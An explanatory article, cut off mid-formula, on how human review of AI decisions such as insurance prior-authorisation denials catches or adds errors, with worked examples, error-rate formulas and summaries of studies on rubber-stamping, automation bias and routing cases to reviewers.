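# Human review and feedback as checks on deployed AI decisions

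## What human review of AI decisions consists of

In human review of AI decisions, a person examines an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it, before or after it takes effect. Insurers promise such review when software assesses claims, and so do hospitals, employers and benefit offices. Some firms also promise it for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with software tools instead of giving a single answer. These organisations usually promise that reviewers will catch mistakes and that their corrections will improve the system. How much of this an organisation can deliver depends on where in the process people review decisions and what information they can see at that point.

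### One request from start to finish

Ruth, an invented patient, has rheumatoid arthritis. Her doctor wants to put her on an expensive infusion drug, and her insurer requires prior authorisation, meaning it must approve the treatment before it will pay. The insurer covers this drug only after two cheaper ones have failed. Both have failed for Ruth, but the proof of one failure is in a scanned letter from a clinic she left years ago. The insurer's AI system extracts the facts from her file, misses the letter, and produces a recommendation to deny, a one-page summary and a draft letter of refusal. The recommendation is wrong, so it counts towards the AI error rate, the share of AI outputs that are wrong before any review.

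Routing is the rule that determines which AI outputs a person reviews. Ruth's insurer lets the software approve clear requests and sends proposed denials to a physician. This design seems sensible. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) consider clear approvals well suited to automation because most requests are approved anyway, and they note that many plans must by law have a medical professional review every denial. Insurers' own accounts fit this pattern. In a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey cited in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), 68% of companies selling individual major medical cover were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorisations, and 12% to deny them. The drawback of this routing is that mistaken approvals go out without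 anyone having seen them.

Ruth's case reaches a physician, who has to approve the denial before it takes effect. If the physician opens the full file and finds the old letter, the physician overrides the denial and Ruth gets her drug. An override is a reviewer's decision to depart from the AI output. Two rates describe how well reviewers do this. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs they reject, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs they reject.

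But the physician may read only the summary, which does not mention the letter. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* points out that AI-written clinical summaries can be concise and coherent and still leave things out. The physician may therefore see no sign that anything is missing. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived notion of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses the more complex requests without seeing an AI-curated summary and its recommendation to deny.

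Suppose the physician signs. An analyst doing live monitoring watches a dashboard that covers thousands of outputs, and sees that denials of infusion drugs have crept up since several clinics began sending records in a new format. This is a sign of drift, a change in a system's accuracy over time caused by changes in the cases or the data. The analyst can suspend the tool for these drugs and send every request for them to clinicians, but won't find Ruth's letter because the dashboard shows only totals.

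A month later, auditors check a sample of finished cases. The most informative kind is a blind audit sample, in which people judge randomly chosen cases afresh without seeing the AI output. The insurer can use it to estimate how often the whole process goes wrong, but it does little for Ruth. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling happens after decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases are outside the sample may live with unnoticed errors.

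Ruth can also appeal, first by asking the insurer to reconsider. If it refuses, patients with private cover in the United States can turn to an external review by a body independent of the plan, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. An appeal is the first check that includes Ruth herself, who remembers the old clinic. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, so it leaves out decisions that patients don't appeal.

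If Ruth wins her appeal, the effect on the model depends on the feedback loop, the path by which overrides, ratings or outcomes change the model or its settings. The insurer's engineers could learn from her case that the software skips scanned letters and fix it, or the appeals department could close the file and tell no one. Mello and colleagues also warn that where models learn from the outputs users accept, staff who fail to correct errors can degrade the tool over time. In such a system, the physician's signature would count as confirmation that denying Ruth was right.

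*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sorts oversight into layers that fit this story fairly well. Real-time oversight can stop or change a single output, systemic oversight examines patterns across many cases and redesigns or retrains the system, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential because a person can step in before the output does harm. That seems right for Ruth, but less clearly so for the next hundred patients with scanned letters, who depend on somebody noticing the pattern.

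### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses three terms that *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces through arguments over military systems. A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete its action without that person's involvement; a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons used the phrase for robots that deliver force only on a human command. A human is "on the loop" when the process runs by itself but the person supervises it and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" when the process runs with no human involvement. At Ruth's insurer, the physician is in the loop, the analyst is on the loop, and humans are out of the loop for automatic approvals.

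*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human-in-the-loop arrangements by how much the person's answers can change the result. It borrows a model from the theory of computation, in which a program can pause to consult an outside source, and treats the person as that source. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the program. In "endpoint action", the program sends the person one significant query, and the answer is the final output. In "involved interaction", the person and the program pass work back and forth with no limit fixed in advance.

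In Ruth's case, an insurer could advertise any of three arrangements as having a human in the loop. A clerk who can only block a letter from going out would be a trivial monitor. A physician who picks "approve" or "deny" at the end performs an endpoint action. A physician who asks why the software counted one failed drug, requests the older records and has the software run again is involved, in Chiodo and colleagues' sense. They think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person gets more chances to notice a problem before the output is final. But the result becomes harder to predict or explain the more often the work changes hands.

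### Recommending and deciding

An AI system that recommends leaves the result to a person, while one that decides produces the result itself. Ruth's insurer officially has a system that recommends denials. But if its physician signs 99 out of every 100 after a few seconds each, the software's output becomes the result for nearly every patient, and there is little practical difference between recommending and deciding.

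The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports in *Meaningful human involvement* that most employers it dealt with on recruitment thought their tools only supported decisions. The evidence indicated that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions with no real human involvement. In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score, but reads the green applications properly, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The same manager therefore makes the decision about successful applicants but only confirms the software's decision about unsuccessful ones.

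Rubber-stamping is the approval of AI outputs without an examination that could have changed the result. Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer without this bias can still rubber-stamp outputs for lack of time.

Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default". The organisation treats the system as if it were operating autonomously and applies effective oversight accordingly. This rule is useful because nobody has to determine how an operator considered a particular recommendation.

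### What it would mean for review to work

If the aim is accuracy, there are two tests, and they compare the reviewed decisions with different things.

A person and an AI working together pass the AI-alone test if they make fewer errors than the AI would by itself. If they don't, the reviewer adds cost and delay without improving accuracy. They pass the person-alone test if they do at least as well as the person would without the AI. If they do worse, the organisation should switch the software off on grounds of accuracy.

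People working with an AI can be more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%, because they rejected some correct answers. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, but people with the AI's help did better than either, at 90%.

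The hotel pattern is closer to the average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in units of the spread of individual scores. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI. The 2024 analysis, of mostly older kinds of AI, had found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23. Because the shortfalls are measured against the better of the two, they apply directly to the AI-alone test only where the AI was better than the person. The results also vary enormously between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular claims office. But they do contradict the assumption that adding a person to a good system must make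 it better.

Both tests are relative, so a process can pass and still be bad. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93% of its accusations wrong when no human took part, and 44% wrong when a reviewer did. People who rely on automation can also gradually lose the ability to do a task unaided, which is called deskilling. This lowers the baseline of the person-alone test, so a combination may pass only because the people have got worse.

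Human reviewers can serve purposes besides accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for the human in the loop, including slowing a process down, taking over when the machine breaks, and protecting somebody's job. They suspect that many reviewers currently play a "stand-in" role, as proof that something has been done about the risks of automation, whether or not it has.

One is accountability, which means Ruth should be able to find out who answers for the denial. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that patients should be able to request a meaningful human reconsideration, understand the reasons, and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. Naming a physician on the letter provides accountability only if the physician had the power, information and time to decide otherwise. If not, the physician becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone",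 a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, which protects the system and the people who designed and bought it.

The other is respect for the person affected. On a strong version of this view, handing a serious decision about someone to a machine is an indignity, and having a human decide removes it simply because the decision-maker is human. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human matters because of what they do, such as taking account of unusual circumstances or letting the person contest the decision. An advantage of the weaker version is that one can check whether the human did these things. By that standard, a physician who never opens Ruth's file does not show her respect.

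Public trust is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors approve treatment plans from a tool called DocBot. Patients may trust the plans more because doctors approve them, even if the doctors' review never changes a plan.

The EDPS defines meaningful human oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", as opposed to a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. It separately defines effective oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or promoting fairness. Under the first definition, a conscientious physician who reads every page but improves no decisions has not provided meaningful oversight. An organisation that claims to have meaningful oversight therefore needs evidence about the decisions themselves.

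### Why an approval log is not enough

The most readily available evidence of human review is a log of who approved what. In a hypothetical example, physicians at two insurers each reviewed 1,000 proposed denials last month.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials signed | 950 | 950 |
| Denials overridden | 50 | 50 |
| AI outputs wrong before review | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers rejected | 50 | 25 |
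| Correct outputs that reviewers rejected | 0 | 25 |
| Decisions wrong after review | 0 | 200 |

The log contains only the top two rows, which are identical for the two insurers. Insurer A's physicians caught every error, while Insurer B's caught one in eight and changed just as many correct decisions to wrong ones. Insurer B's patients therefore received as many wrong decisions as they would have without physician review.

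An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly says this raises questions about how independent the officers' judgement was. But the rate doesn't measure that independence, because officers who examined every case carefully would also agree with the system 95% of the time if it was right 95% of the time.

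Logs are still useful for raising suspicion. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. But to run the AI-alone test, the insurer must find out which outputs were wrong, which it can do with a blind audit sample. The person-alone test also requires physicians to decide some comparable cases without the software. To establish whether Ruth got an answerable decision-maker and a fair hearing, one has to look at the reasons she received and at what the physician had the authority and time to do.

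## When a reviewer reduces errors and when a reviewer adds them

Reviewers reduce errors when they correct the AI's mistakes and add errors when they overturn its correct answers. Whether review passes the AI-alone test depends on the balance between the two, which a short formula can express.

### The error rate after review

Let e be the AI error rate, c the catch rate, f the false override rate and q the share of caught errors that the reviewer corrects. A reviewer might replace one wrong answer with another, for example by noticing that a benefit payment is too low and then setting it too high. If the only options are to approve or deny, q is 1.

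Reviewers leave a share (1 − cq) of the wrong outputs wrong, and they spoil a share f of the correct ones. So:

error rate after review = e(1 − cq) + (1 − e)f

The last term counts every rejected correct output as a new mistake. This is accurate when the only options are to approve or deny, but it overcounts mistakes if a rejection only sends the case to a colleague for a second look.

Suppose an insurer's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them wrong, which means 500 wrong and 9,500 right. Physicians review them all and catch and correct 40% of the wrong ones. That removes 200 errors and leaves 300. If the physicians also reject 5% of the correct decisions, they add 475 errors, for a total of 775, which is 275 more than without review. If they reject only 1% of the correct decisions, they add 95 errors, for a total of 395, which is 105 fewer than without review.

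Review breaks even, removing as many errors as it adds, when the false override rate f equals ecq/(1 − e). In this example, that rate is 200 out of 9,500, or 2.1%.

With two options, this means that more than half of overrides must be right. An insurer can test that with fairly little work. Where the physician agreed with the software, the result is the same with or without review, so other physicians need only reassess a sample of the overridden cases. This will show whether review corrects more errors than it adds, but not how many of the software's errors the reviewing physician missed.

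The break-even point falls quickly as the software improves. In the table, the catch rate stays at 40%, and reviewers are assumed to correct every error they catch.

| AI error rate | Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors that reviewers correct | Break-even false override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 10% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.4% |
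| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 0.04% |

If the better physicians from the example, who reject only 1% of correct outputs, review software with a 1% error rate, they correct 40 errors and add 99, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 159. The physicians are no worse than before, but they have fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly reject. Even a physician who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they rejected more than about 1% of the correct outputs.

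Michigan's MIDAS system is at the other extreme, with an AI error rate of 93%. Almost any reviewer would reduce its errors, because reviewers would have to reject correct accusations 13 times as readily as wrong ones before they added more errors than they removed.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting errors gives them all equal weight, but some are usually worse than others. If a physician signs a mistaken denial, the patient goes without a drug she needs, whereas overturning a correct denial makes the insurer pay for a drug that its rules don't cover.

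Suppose that the 10,000 outputs are all proposed denials and that a mistaken denial does ten times as much harm as a mistaken approval. If a mistaken approval counts as one unit of harm, the 500 mistaken denials cause 5,000 units without review. The physicians who reject 5% of correct outputs leave 300 mistaken denials and add 475 mistaken approvals, for a total of 3,475 units. Their review increases the number of errors by more than half but reduces the harm by about 30%, so it is worth having in this case.

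Review can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. If software recommends sending certain patients to hospital tonight, a reviewer who accepts a mistaken recommendation causes an unnecessary trip, while one who rejects a correct recommendation leaves a seriously ill person at home. This example counts the second error as three times as harmful as the first. The physicians who reject 1% of correct outputs let through 300 unnecessary trips and leave 95 ill people at home. Their review reduces errors from 500 to 395 but raises harm from 500 units to 585.

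In general, review reduces harm when ecq times the harm from an AI error that stands is greater than (1 − e)f times the harm from overturning a correct output. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that in settings such as radiology and bail, it may be worth including people even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided that the people reduce rare but very harmful errors. They suggest performance measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. Somebody has to choose how much weight each kind gets, and an insurer and its patients would probably choose differently. An organisation that chooses the weights after seeing the results can justify almost any process.

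Checking also takes time when there is no mistake to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer checks financial briefs by looking up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In that experiment, a full check takes nine lookups, whether the brief is right or wrong. If the reviewer catches 40% of errors, an organisation needs 50 reviews for each error corrected when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and 250 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

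### Measured rates in the formula

An experiment in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides both rates. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 videos unaided, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how much they agreed with each. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had planted errors.

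The experts objected to 44% of the 26 planted errors and to 10% of the 80 correct outputs. They caught bigger errors more often, objecting to 29% of scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

Suppose that every objection led to an override and every caught error was corrected. Rearranging the formula shows that review by these experts would reduce errors only if the AI's error rate were above f/(f + c), which is 0.10/0.54, or about 18.5%. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 outputs, they would correct 220 errors and create 950, raising the total from 500 to 1,230. If they replaced half of the errors they caught with another wrong score, this threshold would rise to 31%.

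However, the experiment doesn't show how many objections would become overrides, because the experts could revise only their own scores. They did so for 21% of the ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings, but an expert who had already scored a video sensibly had no reason to change that score after seeing a silly one from the AI. If reviewers acted on the same fraction of their justified and unjustified objections, the effect would be smaller but the break-even point would stay at 18.5%.

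A single researcher also set the right answers after seeing the AI's comments, although the experts' ability to tell planted errors from correct scores barely changed under four other ways of setting those answers. A larger worry is that about a quarter of the outputs in this comparison were wrong, and reviewers who see errors less often may behave differently.

Measured catch rates also depend on what counts as a catch. Dong and colleagues counted any low agreement rating. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, were stricter. They gave Chinese undergraduates an AI-written report containing 12 planted errors, including invented citations and logical fallacies, and credited a student only if the student's stated reason identified the actual fault. They also found practically no correlation (0.015) between students' satisfaction and their error detection,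 so asking reviewers how they like the process is a poor way for an organisation to estimate its catch rate.

Tests of individual reviewers usually contain few planted errors, so a reviewer who catches four out of four hasn't shown a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work-sample tests for people who use AI, recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of errors. This reviewer's estimated catch rate is then 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

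### Ability and readiness to object

When reviewers object less often, they spoil fewer correct answers but miss more mistakes. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to report one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, using "sensitivity" for the ability and "response bias" for the readiness to report an error.

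One way to picture the theory is that the reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each output. Suspicion tends to be stronger for wrong outputs than for correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes some threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both the catch rate and the false override rate. To raise only the catch rate, the reviewer has to get better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

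Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average feeling for wrong outputs and the average for correct ones. The criterion is the position of the threshold, and a higher one means a more reluctant reviewer. In the symbols used above, the formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* are:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

criterion = −½[z(c) + z(f)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects correct and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0.

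The physicians in the worked example all catch 40% of errors. Those who reject 5% of correct outputs have a d′ of about 1.4 and add errors overall, while those who reject 1% have a d′ of about 2.1 and reduce them. An insurer can't turn the first group into the second by telling them to be more careful about overriding. If physicians with a d′ of 1.4 became cautious enough to reject only 1% of correct outputs, they would catch only about 17% of the wrong ones, and there would be slightly more errors after review than the original 500.

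A reviewer with a given sensitivity has a best threshold for objecting. The reviewer should object only if the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a wrong output than from a correct one. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the required likelihood ratio equals the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones, which is 19 to 1 at an AI error rate of 5% and 99 to 1 at 1%. If missing an error is ten times as harmful as overturning a correct output, the required ratio is one-tenth as large.

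The experts in the EduPanel experiment had a d′ of about 1.1. If their AI were wrong 5% of the time, and missing an error were as harmful as rejecting a correct output, their best policy would be to object almost never. They would catch about 2% of the errors, and total mistakes, including wrongly rejected outputs, would fall from 500 to 497 per 10,000 outputs. If missing an error were ten times as harmful, their best policy would catch about half of the errors and reject about 13% of the correct outputs, which is close to what they did. Their readiness to object is therefore reasonable when missed errors are especially harmful or the AI is unreliable.

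This calculation assumes, for convenience, that the feelings follow two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true. The assumption implies that a planted error should receive a lower agreement rating than a correct output about 79% of the time, which is close to the 77% that Dong and colleagues measured.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar model of people deciding whether to accept an AI's advice. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, people do best if they lean neither towards accepting the advice nor towards rejecting it. When the AI is more accurate, they do better if they lean towards accepting, but this can hurt when the person is more accurate. Whether reviewers should be told to be sceptical therefore depends on how accurate the system is compared with them.

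Overall accuracy can hide a reviewer's threshold for rejecting AI outputs, a problem that *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises about evaluations of AI tools. Suppose an insurer's AI gets 20% of 10,000 decisions wrong. One reviewer catches half of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct outputs, while a second catches 40% and rejects 2.5%. Both leave 1,400 wrong decisions, but the first misses 1,000 AI errors and creates 400, while the second misses 1,200 and creates 200. If missed errors cost the insurer more than new ones, it should prefer the first reviewer, but it can't learn this from overall accuracy.

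Sensitivity also depends on what the reviewer can see. Gaube and colleagues distinguish whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely from whether the person can notice them. Ruth's physician, who reads only the AI's summary, has no cue that an old letter exists. Opening the full file would help, but telling the physician to be more suspicious would mostly produce more overrides of correct denials.

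### Errors that reviewers rarely see

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

The effect also occurs among experts. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the additions were so gradual that they raised the overall share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer.

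The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to a shift in the threshold, meaning that when cancer is rare, radiologists are less willing to call an ambiguous image suspicious and more willing to stop looking. But by the formula above, d′ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, which would mean some loss of ability as well. The clinic figure is rough, though, because the false alarm rate there comes from 50 images, each read once.

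The comparison has an unavoidable weakness because the radiologists knew they were in a study when they were in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport security staff and for drivers watching for hazards, and reports that much of the research on remedies has found the effect hard to reduce.

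Adding reviewers does not always catch more errors, because a majority vote will miss any error that most reviewers miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people labelled images and the researchers varied how common the target was. As targets became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose, both in individual judgements and in combined ones. Combining judgements usually reduced both kinds of mistake. But in one experiment, when targets made up only 10% of the images, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining their judgements did not reduce the misses.

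Few experiments directly test how human review affects AI errors. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (2024), Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues asked people to find a T among similar L-like shapes. A mock AI marked its answer with a blue box, and the researchers set its accuracy between 50% and 95%.

People did better overall with a more accurate AI, because they had more correct boxes to agree with. But they became worse at noticing when the AI had put a box around an L instead of a T, even though they only had to look inside the box. Almost everyone caught this error when the AI was right half of the time, and significantly fewer did when it was right 95% of the time. When the AI failed to mark a T, people using it were less likely to find the T than people who searched without AI.

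The evidence for the effect of accuracy is modest. In the 95% condition, each person saw only two errors of each type. In a follow-up experiment where each person saw only one type of error, the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant, although the trend for wrongly placed boxes and unmarked Ts was in the same direction. Beliefs about accuracy also seem to matter. Among people who used the AI that was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for those who judged its accuracy correctly.

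Part of the low-prevalence effect is sensible, because the best threshold for flagging an error rises as errors become rarer. Evans and colleagues call the effect probably adaptive in most natural circumstances. It becomes a problem when a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Reviewers then need to stay suspicious of outputs that are nearly always right, which people seem to find difficult.

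### Letting people adjust a prediction

The formula treats every decision as right or wrong, but many AI outputs are numbers, which a reviewer can move closer to the truth or further from it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. They chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or another person. The researchers had matched the two sources so that their predictions never differed by more than two percentiles. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the predictions unchanged and 184 could adjust them.

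Predictions were off by an average of 17.4 percentiles when people could not adjust them and 18.0 when they could. The increase is small, but a safeguard should reduce the error.

Participants changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't rubber-stamping them, but they weren't more likely to change the worst ones. They adjusted 60% of the predictions that were off by at least 26 percentiles and 64% of the more accurate ones. When they adjusted the bad predictions, they also moved them less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

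A likely reason is that the participants had the same nine facts as the model. A profile that misleads the model will probably mislead a person too, and nothing on the screen shows that the prediction is bad. A physician who can telephone Ruth's old clinic is in a better position. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that experts might intervene more skilfully but might also follow the recommendations less closely, which could reduce accuracy.

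The chance to adjust also raised the share of choices in favour of the model by 7 percentage points, from 66%, and people's confidence in their submitted predictions from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale. Human review can therefore make people more comfortable with a system while making its results slightly worse.

### What the pooled experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are quite relevant to human review. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, but the result depended heavily on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 in Hedges' g, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short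 of the AI by 0.54.

If there are two options and the AI is right more often than the reviewer, the AI is also right in most of the cases where they disagree. A reviewer who overrides the AI at every disagreement is only as accurate as they would be without it. To improve on a more accurate AI, the reviewer has to know which of its decisions to override. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

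The type of task mattered too. Combinations fell short by 0.27 in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, which include most reviews of claims, diagnoses and job applications. In tasks where people created content, the estimate was a gain of 0.19, but it was based on only 34 results and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These experiments used AI that is now outdated, and there was some reason to think the shortfall might be temporary. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when it included only studies from 2022–23. But more capable AI has not, on average, made people better at improving on it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the shortfall again in 2026 when they pooled experiments on generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies.

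A more hopeful result in the 2026 analysis is that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, measured against both people alone and the better of the two alone. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The newer comparison is still exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways that explain the gain.

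## How cases are chosen for human review

The rule that selects cases for human review limits how many errors reviewers can catch, because they see only the selected cases. It also limits how many correct outputs they can mistakenly change, which can matter just as much.

In the earlier example, physicians with a 40% catch rate and a 5% false override rate reviewed all 10,000 insurance decisions and raised the number of errors from 500 to 775. Suppose the insurer instead sends them only 1,000 cases, chosen well enough to include 300 of the 500 errors. The same physicians correct 120 errors and wrongly override 35 of the 700 correct decisions, which leaves 415 errors. Review now reduces errors even though the physicians are no better than before, but nobody reviews the other 200 errors.

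This calculation may understate the benefit, because errors make up 30% of the cases these physicians see instead of 5%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

### The common rules

The simplest rule is to review every decision. The organisation doesn't have to rely on the software to identify its own mistakes, and reviewers have a chance to catch every error. But this is also the most expensive rule, especially when errors are rare.

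A second rule selects cases by confidence. Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to each output, and the organisation sends any output that scores below a threshold to a person. This works if errors tend to get low scores, but it misses errors with high scores, and Ruth's denial could easily be one. The software missed her old letter, so it has a file showing one failed drug and a rule requiring two, and nothing in that information would lower the score. The denial might score 0.99, and this rule would then never send her request to a physician.

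An organisation can instead route cases by stakes, sending people those where a mistake would do the most harm, however confident the software is. Some UK government guidance combines the two approaches. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) reports that the guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers. A stakes rule can catch confident errors, but somebody has to judge the stakes before knowing all the facts, often using information from the software itself. If the software misreads a severe illness as a mild one, that mistake both makes the output wrong and keeps the case from reaching a reviewer. A stakes rule can also miss small errors that add up. For example, a benefits office that checks only large awards might never notice that it underpays thousands of households by $60 a month.

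Ruth's insurer reviews only proposed denials. Suppose its software approves 9,000 requests, 270 of them wrongly, and proposes to deny 1,000, 100 of them wrongly. Even if physicians caught every mistaken denial and made no mistakes of their own, the 270 wrong approvals would remain. The insurer might reasonably accept this if it considers mistaken denials much worse than mistaken approvals.

The less obvious problem is that the insurer learns only of cases where the software was too strict, because those are the only errors its physicians find. If engineers respond by making the software more lenient, mistaken approvals will rise unnoticed. The hiring manager in the ICO's case study had the opposite problem. The manager read the green applications properly but glanced at the red ones, and so could discover that the tool had overrated someone but rarely that it had underrated someone. A blind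 audit sample drawn from all outcomes would expose both kinds of error.

### What a confidence score measures

Yorke's experiment illustrates how much a confidence rule depends on technical details. She had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with human coders' labels. She tried eight set-ups, which differed in features such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

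Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to all eight, under which a person would review any output with a score below 0.99. The share of outputs that would go to review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

The rule helped in the default set-up, where it flagged 36% of outputs. The unflagged outputs were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the model's errors would have reached a reviewer. In the set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, so fewer than 3% of errors could have reached a reviewer. The two set-ups were about equally accurate, so a manager who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference.

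The reason may be a flaw in how the procedure extracted the score. It took the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one position in its text. When the model reasons first, that position may come before the final answer, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a public body could easily build the same flaw into its own system while still promising in its policy that people review uncertain outputs.

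Another option is to run several set-ups and send a person the cases where they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, this would have sent 291 of 1,199 questions for review. But on another 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same label and the human coders had chosen a different one. Those 191 were just over half of the default set-up's errors. All eight used the same model, so it isn't surprising that they shared many mistakes.

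"Error" here means disagreement with the human coders, who may sometimes have been wrong. For instance, the coders classified a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis as law and crime, while three set-ups classified it as social welfare, which seems just as defensible. The experiment shows which outputs would have been sent to reviewers, but no reviewers took part, so it doesn't show what they would have done with those outputs.

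### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold selects cases only by how likely the AI is to be wrong, so it can send people cases that they would get wrong even more often. In "learning to defer", engineers train a model on records of both the AI's decisions and people's decisions to hand over the cases a person would judge better.

Let r be 1 if the system hands a case to a person and 0 if the AI decides it. Training looks for the rule that makes the average of this quantity as small as possible:

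(1 − r) × AI's error + r × (person's error + k)

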